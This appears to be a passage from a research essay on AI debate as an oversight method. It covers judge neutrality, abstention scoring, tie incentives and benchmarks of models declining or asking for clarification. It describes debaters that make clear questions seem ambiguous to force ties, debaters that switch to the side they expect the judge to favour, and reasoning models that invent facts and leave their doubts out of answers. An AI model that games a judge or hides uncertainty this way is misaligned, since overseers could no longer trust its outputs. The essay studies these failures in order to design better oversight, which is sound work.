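Researchers can test whether a protocol makes open questions look settled by comparing the spread of its verdicts with the spread of answers from informed people. They can't use accuracy, because an open question has no correct answer to compare the verdict with. Suppose 60 per cent of careful readers say that Joe caused his son's injury and 40 per cent say he didn't. If a judge says yes after every debate, the protocol makes the question look much more settled than it is.

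The Jensen-Shannon divergence puts a number on this gap. For each possible answer, let *p* be the share of people who give it, *q* the share of verdicts for it, and *m* the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

where the sums run over the possible answers. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. A judge who always says yes about Joe scores 0.24. A judge who always declares a tie scores 0.007 if a tie counts as half a verdict for each side. But a judge who flips a coin scores about the same, because those verdicts also come out half and half.

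The human answers must come from people who understand the question, and there must be some reason to think their disagreement isn't a mistake. If 40 per cent of people miscount the primes, for example, a protocol shouldn't match their answers.

*Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) uses entropy to measure how divided the participants in a debate are and to decide when the debate can stop. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if they split evenly. With seven participants, a 6–1 split is enough to stop, but a 5–2 split isn't. If the entropy is still too high after five rounds, the protocol takes the majority's answer, so even a persistent 4–3 split produces a single verdict. This is reasonable for the study's four datasets, which all have answer keys. On an open question, the persistent split might be the most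 useful thing to report.

Researchers can also check whether the verdict stays the same when they change something that shouldn't matter, such as the debaters' sides or speaking order, the wording of the question, or the judge. Wording matters even for questions of fact. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) reports that models' accuracy varied strongly with the question's slant, such as whether its phrasing favoured the right answer or a wrong one. It also helps to know a model's opinion before the debate. *Bias in the Mirror* (2024) describes a set-up in which a model first gives its opinion as a number between −10 and 10, then hears two copies of itself argue for and against.

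None of these checks proves that a question is open or determinate. A weak judge may waver on a hard question that has an answer, and several judges with the same bias may agree on a question that has none. Still, a verdict that changes with the judge shouldn't be reported as a finding about the question.

### Neutral when answering, decisive when judging

Radharapu and colleagues collected 905 no-consensus questions from ten datasets to see whether models that stay neutral in conversation also stay neutral as judges. From datasets that recorded people's answers, they mostly chose questions on which no answer had more than 70 per cent support. They tested five models in four ways.

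- As an answerer, the model could take a side or say that the question was debatable.
- As a pairwise judge, it read an argument of up to 100 words for each side, written by a copy of itself, and chose the better one or declared a tie.
- As a pointwise judge, it scored each argument separately out of ten, and equal scores counted as neutral.
- In a debate, two copies argued opposite sides for three rounds, and a third chose the answer most likely to be correct or declared a tie.

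So a neutral result was possible every time. The table averages the percentages of neutral results that Radharapu and colleagues report for the ten datasets.

| Model | Answering | Judging a pair | Scoring separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61 | 6 | 61 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 11 | 33 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 | 0.3 | 38 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 0.4 | 29 | 62 |
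| Mistral 7B | 88 | 13 | 33 | 38 |

On average, the five models were neutral 70 per cent of the time when answering a question, 6 per cent when judging a pair of arguments and 33 per cent when judging a debate. Some individual drops were larger. On unsolved problems such as whether there are parallel universes, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a neutral answer 92 per cent of the time, but it never declared a tie when comparing two arguments and did so after only 7 per cent of debates.

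The models were less neutral after a debate than when they answered alone, and least neutral when they compared two arguments without a debate. Debate produced more ties than plain comparison in about nine in ten of the 50 combinations of model and dataset. In four combinations, all involving Llama models, debate also produced more neutral results than answering alone did. The largest increase was for Llama 3.1 8B on short stories with a missing explanation, where neutrality rose from 10 to 59 per cent.

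This doesn't quite show that debating makes a judge more willing to call a tie, because the two kinds of judge had different instructions. The pairwise judge had to say which response was better, considering qualities such as depth and level of detail. The debate judge had to say which answer was correct, and its instructions said a tie was possible if both answers were equally correct or incorrect. Two defensible answers can be equally correct even if one of the texts defending them is better.

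One of the published transcripts shows the effect of these instructions. When asked whether people should become vegetarian, GPT-4o called it a personal decision and gave arguments on both sides. As a pairwise judge, it chose the argument for yes all three times, explaining that this argument was more comprehensive and cited authorities such as the United Nations. A judge can prefer a text for these reasons without concluding that people should stop eating meat. But a record of only the verdicts would show three votes for vegetarianism and none against.

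The answerers' high neutrality also depended on the instructions. When the team asked GPT-4o the same questions without mentioning a neutral option, its neutrality fell from 73 to 21 per cent on Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, and from 85 to 31 per cent on questions for which the web offers conflicting evidence. Radharapu and colleagues suggest that models' apparent neutrality may be a façade. If so, the models already had leanings, and judging only revealed them.

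A tie can also mean that both answers are inadequate. In another test, GPT-4o compared a bare "yes" with a bare "no". On questions of taste, it returned a tie 99 per cent of the time because it rated both replies as too short to be useful.

The study has no comparable set of questions with known answers, which makes the ties hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie after 45 to 75 per cent of debates on every dataset. If it would also do so when the debate is about whether there are infinitely many primes, it is failing to decide rather than recognising open questions. Some questions in the collection also have answers. The judges tended to say no when asked whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary tract infections. Better trials could settle that, and "no" may well be correct, so choosing a side isn't necessarily a mistake. Radharapu and her co-authors accept that people may disagree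 about which questions belong in the collection, and that developers will sometimes want a model to take a stand.

The team used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the pairwise and pointwise judges' verdicts with people's answers on three kinds of question. The more decisive a judge was, the less its verdicts resembled the human answers. This was almost bound to happen, because the team had selected questions that divided people. The human answers are also only a rough standard, since they were forced choices.

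### Judges matter more than debaters

The team also had each model judge debates between copies of every other model. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, 8 to 11 per cent of debates ended in a tie, depending on which model was debating. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the figure was 62 to 65 per cent. Changing the debaters never moved a judge's tie rate by more than 7 percentage points, but changing the judge could move it by more than 50.

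Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges keep their initial stance whatever the debaters say. Their figures show only how often each judge declared a tie, not which side it chose in the other debates, so they support a narrower claim. Two judges could each declare a tie in a tenth of debates and disagree about all the others.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, recorded which side won debates on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They started with 300 questions and kept the 145 on which four models gave consistent answers when the wording changed. Those models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) then debated one another, and the only judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had to choose a side.

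The judge gave 24 verdicts on each question in simultaneous debates, where neither debater sees the other's argument until the round is over. The debaters swapped sides, and the team swapped the order of their arguments. On average, 84.5 per cent of the verdicts on a question favoured the same stance. In sequential debates, where the debaters take turns, the judge gave 12 verdicts on each question and the average was 85.9 per cent. In consultancies, with eight verdicts on each question, it was 77.7 per cent.

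These figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different numbers of verdicts, and smaller sets tend to be more one-sided by chance. If a judge flipped a coin, the more common verdict would on average make up 58 per cent of 24 verdicts, 61 per cent of 12 and 64 per cent of eight. Allowing for this, the judge was a good deal more consistent in debates than in consultancies.

The consultancy figure is still surprisingly high. The consultant argued for each stance in half of the sessions, so a judge who always believed the consultant would reach only 50 per cent. An average of 77.7 per cent means that about 6.2 of the eight verdicts favoured the same stance. At most four of those could come from sessions where the consultant argued for it. In the other four sessions, the judge must have rejected the consultant's stance more than half the time on average, after hearing arguments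 only for that stance.

It makes sense that debate would make the judge more consistent, because a consultant can sometimes talk a judge out of its view, while in a debate someone also argues for that view. If the two sides argue roughly equally well, their arguments cancel and the judge keeps its initial opinion. When a question has an answer, the true side should have better arguments, so the arguments shouldn't cancel. On a contested question they may cancel, and the verdict will then mostly reflect the judge's initial opinion.

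### Why one judge's consistency proves little

Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity disagrees. If each judged 24 debates about the two painters, Olivia might vote for Matisse every time and Felicity for Picasso. Their consistency wouldn't show that the question has a determinate answer. Repeating a debate with the same judge, like asking one annotator the same question again, shows how firmly that judge holds a view, but not whether other informed judges would share it.

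Agreement between several judges is better evidence, particularly if they started with different opinions. Agreement between model judges may be weaker evidence, even when the models come from different developers, because they learn from much of the same text. They could agree the way British drivers agree about the correct side of the road, because they share a convention.

The choice of questions also made consistency more likely in this experiment. Rewording is one of the checks for false determinacy, and Carro and colleagues had already removed every question on which rewording changed a model's answer. Some of the remaining questions are hardly dilemmas, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have, or whether a judge should accept a bribe. Almost everyone would agree on the answers, so giving the same verdict every time doesn't make these questions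 look more settled than they are. The 84.5 per cent is an average over questions like these and much harder ones.

The order of speaking also affected who won. For each pair of models, the team counted 290 sequential debates, including repeats with the roles reversed, so the second speaker should have won about 145 if order had no effect. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more. Speaking second lets a debater answer the opponent's latest argument and have the last word. *When Order Matters* (2026) examines the opposite effect, a bias towards the first speaker in sequential debates among several models, so the direction may depend on the format. Order probably matters most on questions where the judge has no firm view, which may also be the questions where a tie is most appropriate.

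Debaters were also more persuasive when they argued for the side they had favoured before the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But they didn't measure what the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, believed beforehand. If it already shared the debaters' opinions, they would persuade it more easily when arguing for those opinions, regardless of how good their arguments were.

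Another result from the same paper fits this explanation better. A different model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments that the same debater made for and against the debater's own view, and usually rated those against it as clearer, more relevant and better supported. If those arguments were better and still lost more debates, something other than their quality was influencing the judge. The comparison isn't conclusive, because GPT-5-chat may have biases of its own and rated single arguments instead of whole debates.

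### When both debaters expect to win

Asking debaters how confident they are could give a misleading picture of how settled a question is, as *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) shows. Ten models took part in 60 debates on six policy motions, and privately estimated their chance of winning after each of their three speeches. The average estimate rose from 72.9 per cent after the opening speech to 83.3 per cent after the last.

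Only one side can win a debate, so well-calibrated estimates of each side's own chance of winning would average 50 per cent. But in 61.7 per cent of the debates, both sides finished with an estimate of at least 75 per cent. Prasad and Nguyen call this logically impossible, which is slightly too strong. The debaters hadn't seen each other's latest speech, so both might have had good reason for a high estimate in a particular debate, though estimates that high couldn't be right on average.

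The overconfidence was smaller when each model debated a copy of itself, with estimates rising from 64.1 to 75.2 per cent. When the models were also told that their chance of winning was exactly 50 per cent, their estimates started at an average of 50.0 per cent but still rose to 57.1. Nothing about the opponent could justify this increase, because the opponent was the same model. Asking the models to consider why the other side might win limited the increase to about 3 points, from 67.0 to 70.1 per cent.

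In these estimates, debaters on both sides are normally highly confident of winning, so a protocol that passed on the winner's confidence would make most questions sound settled. The estimates don't show that debating makes a model more certain about the policy itself, because a debater can expect to win without believing that its side is correct.

The experiment also had six AI judges. Different judges reached different verdicts on the same debate, and the same judge sometimes gave a different verdict on a second reading. The side opposing the motion won about 70 per cent of the time, although the researchers had tried to make the motions fair to both sides. Prasad and Nguyen decided that they couldn't say who had really won. That may be because their judges were poor, but debates about public policy may often have had no right verdict.

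### Controversial claims that have an answer

Other experiments have shown that arguments can overcome a judge's prior view, at least on questions of fact. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a study in which people judged claims about COVID-19. The judges couldn't see the scientific sources and had to rely on what AI debaters or consultants told them. Debate led to more accurate and better calibrated judgments than consultancy did, even among people with strong prior beliefs. A repeat of the comparison with 184 claims about climate change used only AI models as judges.

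Many people dispute these claims, but each one is labelled true or false and evidence can settle it, so they are determinate in the terms used here. A debate that leads a sceptical judge to accept a true claim has corrected an error. But if the question is whether to paralyse one patient to save four, a judge who changes sides may only have adopted the values of the better debater.

Researchers could look at which way people's views move after a debate. Good evidence about a vaccine should bring people who started on opposite sides towards the same answer, whichever debater was more eloquent. On a contested question, a good debate might leave people divided but better able to explain what they disagree about. Researchers who counted only how many people changed their minds in the expected direction would record that debate as a failure.

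Judges are also prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what they already believe. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who were checking an AI model's answers and knew it was usually but not always right. In the first of two studies, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75 per cent of the time. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before they talked to it. Reading the arguments did not improve accuracy overall, but it did when the model was wrong. Because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, a benefit limited to those questions could easily be too small to show in the overall figure.

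In the second study, people who checked the model's long answers by searching online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. This suggests that the effort of researching a question can make people surer of an answer whether or not they have found good reasons for it. Reading a long debate might have the same effect, although the study didn't test debates.

Recchia and colleagues argue that a fair test of an oversight protocol must include judges' bias toward the answer they think the system prefers, since real judges will often know or guess which one it is. That seems especially important for open questions. If a question has no correct answer, no later discovery can correct a judge who has seen the system's answer and expects it to be right.

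### Comparison, judge or contest

Judges seem to name a winner mainly because they are asked to compare two answers. In the experiment by Radharapu and her co-authors, models nearly stopped giving neutral verdicts when they compared two arguments, even though no debate had taken place. The model judge that Zhang and colleagues tested also named a winner for most pairs of chatbot responses that people disagreed about. Both experiments allowed ties, so the judges weren't forced to choose.

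Scoring each answer separately fully restored neutrality only for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which went from 6 per cent to 61, the same as when it answered the questions itself. The other four models reached only 29 to 38 per cent, which suggests that comparison is not the whole explanation. But equal scores are a fairly crude sign of neutrality, because a judge can consider both answers defensible and still give one an extra point for style.

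The judge's prior view seems to be the main influence on which side wins. This would explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku gave such consistent verdicts even when the debaters, their sides and the order of their arguments changed. CHAL, a debate system whose designers can choose the judge model's values, provides more direct evidence. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, found that changing those values changed the overall course of the debate. But a judge's view can change, as the COVID-19 study and the advantage of speaking second both show.

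There is less evidence that the contest itself makes open questions look settled. Debaters become more confident as they argue, even when they know the odds are even. But the only study that compared judges with and without a debate found more ties after the debate. A contest may make debaters more certain while showing the judge that both sides have a case.

The experiments also used unusually rigid debate formats. Carro and her co-authors forbade their debaters to concede, and Radharapu's team used a critic to keep each side from giving ground. Debaters who must take opposite sides and can't concede have no way to agree that a question is open.

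Letting both debaters choose their answers, as in the original proposal, wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Carro and colleagues asked models which side they wanted to defend, sometimes after describing the judge as likely to reject their view. The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to prefer when they were given this description, but rarely switched otherwise. Two debaters who agree on an answer may therefore only have made the same guess about what the judge prefers.

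A better experiment would keep the judge's instructions the same and change only what the judge reads. One group of judges would see the question alone, another would also see the two opening arguments, and a third would see the rebuttals as well. The researchers would record each judge's opinion beforehand, use judges with different opinions, and mix open questions with determinate ones of similar difficulty. They would also need current models, because Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models date from 2024, and a more capable judge might be better at recognising that both sides have a case, or at finding reasons to prefer one.

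### A verdict as a decision

Defenders of debate can reply that it was never meant to be neutral. A model that calls every difficult question debatable isn't much help to someone who has to act. A debate at least shows what can be said on each side, and often raises considerations the judge would have missed. Giovannelli and Kent go further and argue that debate is most valuable for what they call defeasible questions, on which better reasoning could in principle defeat any position. They cite evidence that on questions with known answers, much of the benefit of debate among several models comes simply from majority voting.

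In one system, each participant keeps an explicit list of its claims, evidence, assumptions and uncertainties, and revises the list when others attack it. A reader can then see which assumption a conclusion depends on. This could be very useful for a question like whether viruses are alive, where the main task is to discover that the answer depends on a definition.

The same system also shows how a format can add unwarranted confidence. Each participant tries to increase the strength of its main thesis, which by default is

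*s* = average strength of its claims × *n*/(*n* + 1)

where *n* is the number of claims. With one claim of strength 0.8, the thesis has a strength of 0.4. With nine such claims, it reaches 0.72. Breadth may well be a virtue in an argument, but two participants with opposite conclusions can both reach 0.72, so the number doesn't indicate how likely either conclusion is to be true. A reader who sees only one participant's score might easily take it for a probability.

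A second defence is that a verdict is a decision, not a claim of certainty. GPT-4o's verdict on vegetarianism, for example, can be read as choosing the better essay. This defence is fair if people who use the verdict know it is only a decision and can read the arguments on both sides. It might hold for a protocol that helps someone during deployment, although Recchia's second study suggests that people can gain confidence from their research even when the answer is wrong.

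The defence works less well in training, because the model learns from the reward and not from a note about what the verdict meant. In experiments by Michael and colleagues, human judges picked the correct answer to questions about stories in 84 per cent of debates. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the same stance in 84.5 per cent of its verdicts on subjective questions. A model trained on either set of verdicts would be rewarded for one answer about five times as often as for the other. It would learn to give that answer with similar confidence in both cases, even though the answer is a fact about a story in the first case and one judge's opinion in the second.

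## Abstaining, declaring a tie and asking for clarification

Letting the judge decline to rule is the obvious way to avoid unwarranted verdicts on open questions, but a judge can decline for several reasons, and the asker needs to know which one applies. Declining must also carry a penalty, because otherwise a losing debater would always try to get the judge to decline.

### What declining can mean

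"I can't tell" implies that the question has an answer. It suits a question that is determinate but unknown, such as whether Richard III murdered the princes, and it prompts a search for more evidence. "Neither answer is correct as asked" suits a borderline case, such as whether viruses are alive, or a question with a false premise, such as whether the King of France is bald. "Say which you mean" suits an ambiguous question, such as how many primes there are between 0 and 5, where the answer depends on whether 5 is included.

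None of these replies quite fits a contested question. Abstaining implies that the question has a correct answer, and declaring a tie implies that it doesn't. Reporting that informed people disagree leaves this open.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram. "I don't know" would be true but useless, while asking for the dog's weight would solve the problem. The benchmark nevertheless counts both replies as abstentions, along with caveats and partial answers.

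The scoring instructions in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) set separate criteria for unanswerable, underspecified and subjective questions. The model should recognise that it doesn't know the answer to an unanswerable question, and that an underspecified request is unclear. On a subjective question, it should say that there is no single objective answer, but the instructions also accept a reply that the answer isn't known. A model could therefore get credit on a contested question by claiming not to know the answer.

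### Chow's rule

C. Chow worked out in 1970 when a recognition system should decline to classify something. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, abstaining costs *c*, and a right answer costs nothing. If the best available answer has a probability *p* of being correct, giving it costs 1 − *p* on average. Abstaining is cheaper when *c* is less than 1 − *p*, so the rule is to abstain when

*p* < 1 − *c*

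If the penalty is 0.1 for abstaining and 1 for a wrong answer, the judge should answer only when at least 90 per cent sure. With two options, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a judge should never abstain if the penalty for abstaining is above 0.5.

Abstaining more often makes the remaining answers more accurate but lowers coverage, the share of questions answered. Suppose a judge with well-calibrated confidence is 95 per cent sure on 40 questions, 75 per cent sure on 30 and 55 per cent sure on another 30. Its expected accuracy is 77 per cent if it answers all 100 questions, and rises to 95 per cent if it answers only the first 40, which reduces coverage to 40 per cent.

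| Cost of abstaining | Abstains when confidence is below | Questions answered | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 100 | 77% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 70 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 40 | 95% |

The best row depends on how bad an error is compared with no answer. Someone has to decide this, and the judgment will differ between a quiz and a drug dose.

Abstaining can prevent many wrong answers while losing few right ones. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to be more or less cautious depending on an instruction in the prompt. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent of problems compared with ordinary training, while right answers fell by 3.1 percentage points.

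### When there is no probability of being correct

Chow's rule requires a probability that an answer is correct. Richard III either murdered the princes or didn't, so the probability that he did is well defined even if the evidence is poor. If a contested question has no determinate correct answer, there is no such probability, and even people who think it has a correct answer have no agreed way to estimate the probability that a given answer is correct.

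A judge could substitute another number, such as the 60 per cent of people in the earlier example who would let one patient be paralysed to save four. Under the rule, the judge would then abstain if the penalty for abstaining were 0.3 and answer yes if it were 0.45. Raising the penalty would produce a moral verdict, though nobody had learned anything about the dilemma. If 95 per cent of people agreed, the judge would answer yes under either penalty, but this would show only that the answer is popular.

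Michael and colleagues told their judges to report the probability that each answer was the one the question writer had specified. Judges can estimate this probability for any question with an answer key. It is a sensible stand-in for the truth when the question is about a story, but for the question about the paralysed patient it would only be a prediction of which answer the writer chose.

On vague questions, the rule tends to give an acceptable output for a poor reason. An epistemicist judge who gives each answer about viruses a probability of 0.5 will abstain whenever the penalty for abstaining is below 0.5. A judge who follows Fine and thinks neither answer is true will abstain whenever the penalty is below 1. But the rule lets a judge who gives no verdict say only "I can't tell", so the asker wouldn't learn that the case is borderline.

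The rule is easier to extend to underspecified questions. Suppose that asking for clarification carries a penalty *a*, and that the reply would let the judge answer correctly. The judge should then ask when *a* is smaller than both *c* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is now the chance that the asker meant the most likely reading. If 70 per cent of people who ask about the primes between 0 and 5 mean to include 5, guessing has an expected penalty of 0.3, so asking is better than guessing if *a* is below 0.3. For the primes between 0 and 10, every reading gives four, so there is no reason to ask. The calculation doesn't apply if the asker's reply wouldn't settle the question, as it may not for viruses.

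Work on abstention usually sets aside questions without a determinate correct answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that its definition of an error doesn't cover cases where a user asks about phones, means landlines and gets an answer about mobiles. It also calls the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy". *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) presents a protocol in which a person checks a model's claim in small steps, but it excludes every statement that lacks a definite truth value.

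### Why a losing debater wants a tie

Suppose a debater scores 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A debater with a 20 per cent chance of winning expects to score 0.2, so a tie would gain them 0.3. Their opponent expects to score 0.8 and would lose 0.3. If either debater could call a tie without penalty, whoever expected to lose would always do so, and even the clearest questions would end without a verdict.

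In practice, the debater has to persuade the judge, and the easiest way may be to make a clear question seem ambiguous, as dishonest debaters did in 2019 by objecting that questions were poorly specified. If the attempt succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the odds unchanged, the debater's expected reward rises from 0.2 to 0.35. Even if a failed attempt meant certain defeat, the tactic would still raise the expected reward if it worked more than 40 per cent of the time. A model can learn the tactic in training without planning it, if it tries it by chance and is rewarded.

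The same rewards also discourage some honest ties. Suppose the judge leans towards calling viruses alive, so the debater arguing that they are has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Admitting that the case is borderline would lower that debater's expected reward by 0.2. A tie option therefore works worst when the judge leans strongly towards one answer, which is also when a verdict on an open question is most misleading.

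A protocol could rule out ties altogether. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies rules that give each debater a probability of winning, with the two probabilities adding up to 1. In its example, a politician wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. Two economists who know all the history argue opposite sides, and each must submit four supporting cases. Both can easily find four, so the politician can't tell from the cases alone which side is better supported. But the politician can rank every possible set of four at random in advance and choose the economist whose set ranks higher. If 32 cases support one side and 8 the other, the better-supported side can choose from 35,960 sets and its opponent from 70, so the better-supported side should win about 99.8 per cent of the time.

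With 20 cases on each side, the same rule would pick either side with equal probability. Heckett and Conitzer measure an error by how much worse the wrong winner is for the politician, so a random choice between two equally good policies counts as no error. That is reasonable for the decision, but someone who sees only the result can't tell whether the winner had a 50 or a 99.8 per cent chance of winning. Repeating the contest with new random rankings would reveal the difference.

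Other protocols assign the doubtful cases to one side. In their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the judge that Alice wins if her original answer is correct and Bob wins if it isn't. If she relied on an advanced result without proving it, the judge had to mark her solution incorrect. This strictness makes sense in mathematics, where the burden of proof is on the solver. On an open question, Bob would win whether Alice was wrong, had failed to prove her case, or had answered one of two fair readings of the question.

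### Making a tie harder to claim

Nobody seems to have tested a remedy for these incentives in a debate, so the case for any remedy is mostly theoretical. The simplest idea is to make a tie worth less than half a win. If a tie is worth 0.1, the debater with a 20 per cent chance of winning no longer wants one. But two debaters with even chances on an open question won't want one either, because each would give up 0.4 on average. Both would accept a tie only if it were worth at least 0.5, which is far too much on a clear question.

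A lower value also means the debate is no longer zero-sum. If a tie is worth 0.1 to each debater, they get 0.2 between them, compared with 1 if somebody wins, so they share an interest in making every question look settled. If a tie were worth 0.6 each, they would share an interest in making every question look open. Any shared interest is a problem because debate relies on each side having a reason to expose the other. Demski's scoring, in which one side gains 1 and the other loses 2, has the same drawback.

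Finding a good value by trial and error may be difficult too. Arora and colleagues trained a small network to cross a maze. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a smaller reward for retreating to a safe square, and nothing for hitting a wall or running out of time. When the reward for retreating was 0.1, the network learned to ignore the safe square under a standard training method. At 0.2, it reached the goal some of the time but soon stopped improving. At every value they tried from 0.3 upwards, it went to the safe square every time. A network that seldom reaches the goal gets more reward by retreating, and once it always retreats, it can't learn from reaching the goal.

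Their solution was to change the training objective. With a fallback reward of *c*, it becomes

(1 − *c*) log P(success) + *c* log P(success or fallback)

The logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero, so the training keeps pushing the model towards success even when success has become rare. This prevented the collapse in the maze, in mathematics and in the game Minesweeper. In Minesweeper, a fallback reward of 0.5 also raised the share of games won from 67.4 to 77.4 per cent and cut errors from 17.0 to 6.0 per cent, compared with training that gave no credit for playing safe. None of these tasks has a judge whom the model can persuade that the question is unclear, so the method might stop debaters from settling into permanent ties but still reward them for making a question seem unclear.

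A more promising remedy is to treat "this question has no determinate answer" as a claim that a debater must defend. The debater would have to state two readings, show that the asker could fairly have meant either, and show that they give different answers. The opponent would win by refuting any of these points, and the rewards would remain 1 and 0. The claim would succeed for a question about the primes between 0 and 5 but fail for one about the primes between 0 and 10. A debater with a 20 per cent chance of winning the ordinary way would make the claim only if its chance of surviving were higher than that.

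Irving and colleagues come closest to this in suggesting that a debater who admits ignorance must show that it is justified. They also propose letting the judge punish a debater for misleading behaviour that the opponent reveals, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. This would directly discourage muddying, provided the opponent can show that the objection was misleading and not merely mistaken.

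The demand for two readings works best on underspecified questions. Almost any word has some second reading, so even there the asker, or someone like the question-definer of 2019, would have to decide which readings are fair. On the virus question, the debater would need to offer two reasonable places to draw the boundary instead of two things the asker might have meant. A contested question may have only one reading, so the debater would have to show that people who agree on the facts still reach different answers, and name the values that divide them. A judge would find this harder to check than a count of primes. A debater could also use this test to present a fringe view of a factual question as one side of a reasonable dispute.

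A protocol could instead add a third debater who argues only that the question has no determinate answer. The judge would choose among yes, no and the third debater's claim, and the winner would receive 1. This removes the weak debater's motive for making the question seem unclear, because losing to the third debater is no better than losing to the main opponent. But the third debater would always have that motive, much like the critic in Kenton's experiment that picked at the wording of mathematics problems. If nearly all the training questions were clear, it would mostly practise quibbling. The zero-sum guarantee is also weaker with three players, since two can cooperate against the third. It might be better to have the third debater argue before the main debate, in a short hearing on whether the question is ready to be debated.

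### How well models abstain and ask

All these designs need a judge that can recognise an open question. Researchers have measured whether models decline to answer questions that have no good answer as posed, which is a related ability.

AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset that *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) still cites, was an early attempt to handle ambiguous factual questions. Systems had to find the plausible answers to a question and write a separate version of the question for each answer. This suits a protocol that can't ask the user for clarification, though the list of answers gets long if the question has many readings.

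AbstentionBench is broader, with over 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. It includes questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing context, unclear intentions, subjective answers and answers that may have changed since the model's training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that the models handled only unknown answers well, the category that Chow's rule fits best. Some models were nearly perfect on one set of known unknowns but hardly ever abstained on a set of medical dialogues with missing details. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 did about as well as the 8-billion-parameter version.

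Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science questions. When a question lacked necessary facts, they often invented them. They sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer. The researchers suspect that the training rewarded definite answers. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped considerably, so part of the problem was that the models didn't treat abstaining as an option.

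These were models from 2024 and early 2025. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found the same weakness in newer reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They also asked 83 people to judge whether questions were answerable. The people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and recognised the unanswerable ones more reliably than the models did. The models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information, but then kept reasoning. Penalising any reasoning after that point improved abstention by 14.7 per cent on average and shortened the reasoning by 44 per cent.

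Other studies suggest that models detect more than their answers show. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models could often identify an ambiguity when asked about it, but rarely asked for clarification when given only the ambiguous question. Adding retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. This may be a problem for debate, which also gives the judge a lot of extra text.

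A protocol could use this finding with fairly little extra work by asking the judge, before it sees any arguments, whether the question has more than one fair reading. If it does, the protocol would send the question back to the asker and start the debate only after the asker replied.

Researchers have begun to train models to ask for clarification as well as abstain. *EARS* (2026) describes several such efforts, including Abstain-R1, which rewards a model both for abstaining on an underspecified request and for then asking for clarification. *EARS* also warns that test questions made by altering answerable ones may not resemble the questions people actually ask. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) treats clarifying, abstaining and answering as options a model has to choose between in conversation, which is closer to what an oversight judge needs than a single score for abstention.

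A single score may not show why a model abstained. Arora and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and tested it on a sample of 8,220 questions from AbstentionBench. Its F1 score, which balances missed abstentions against unnecessary ones, rose from 0.472 to 0.677 as the prompt made it more cautious. An ordinary model of the same size scored 0.590. The trained model could abstain only by writing "I don't know", and it did so both when a question had no answer and when a problem was merely too hard. An overseer would need to know which reason applied, but Arora and colleagues point out that the benchmark doesn't distinguish between them.

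### How grading teaches guessing

One explanation for why models tend not to abstain is that their tests give no credit for it. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, even a wild guess does better on average than "I don't know". Kalai et al. (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers choose data and training methods partly by these scores, so the scoring encourages models to guess even if nobody rewards guessing directly during training.

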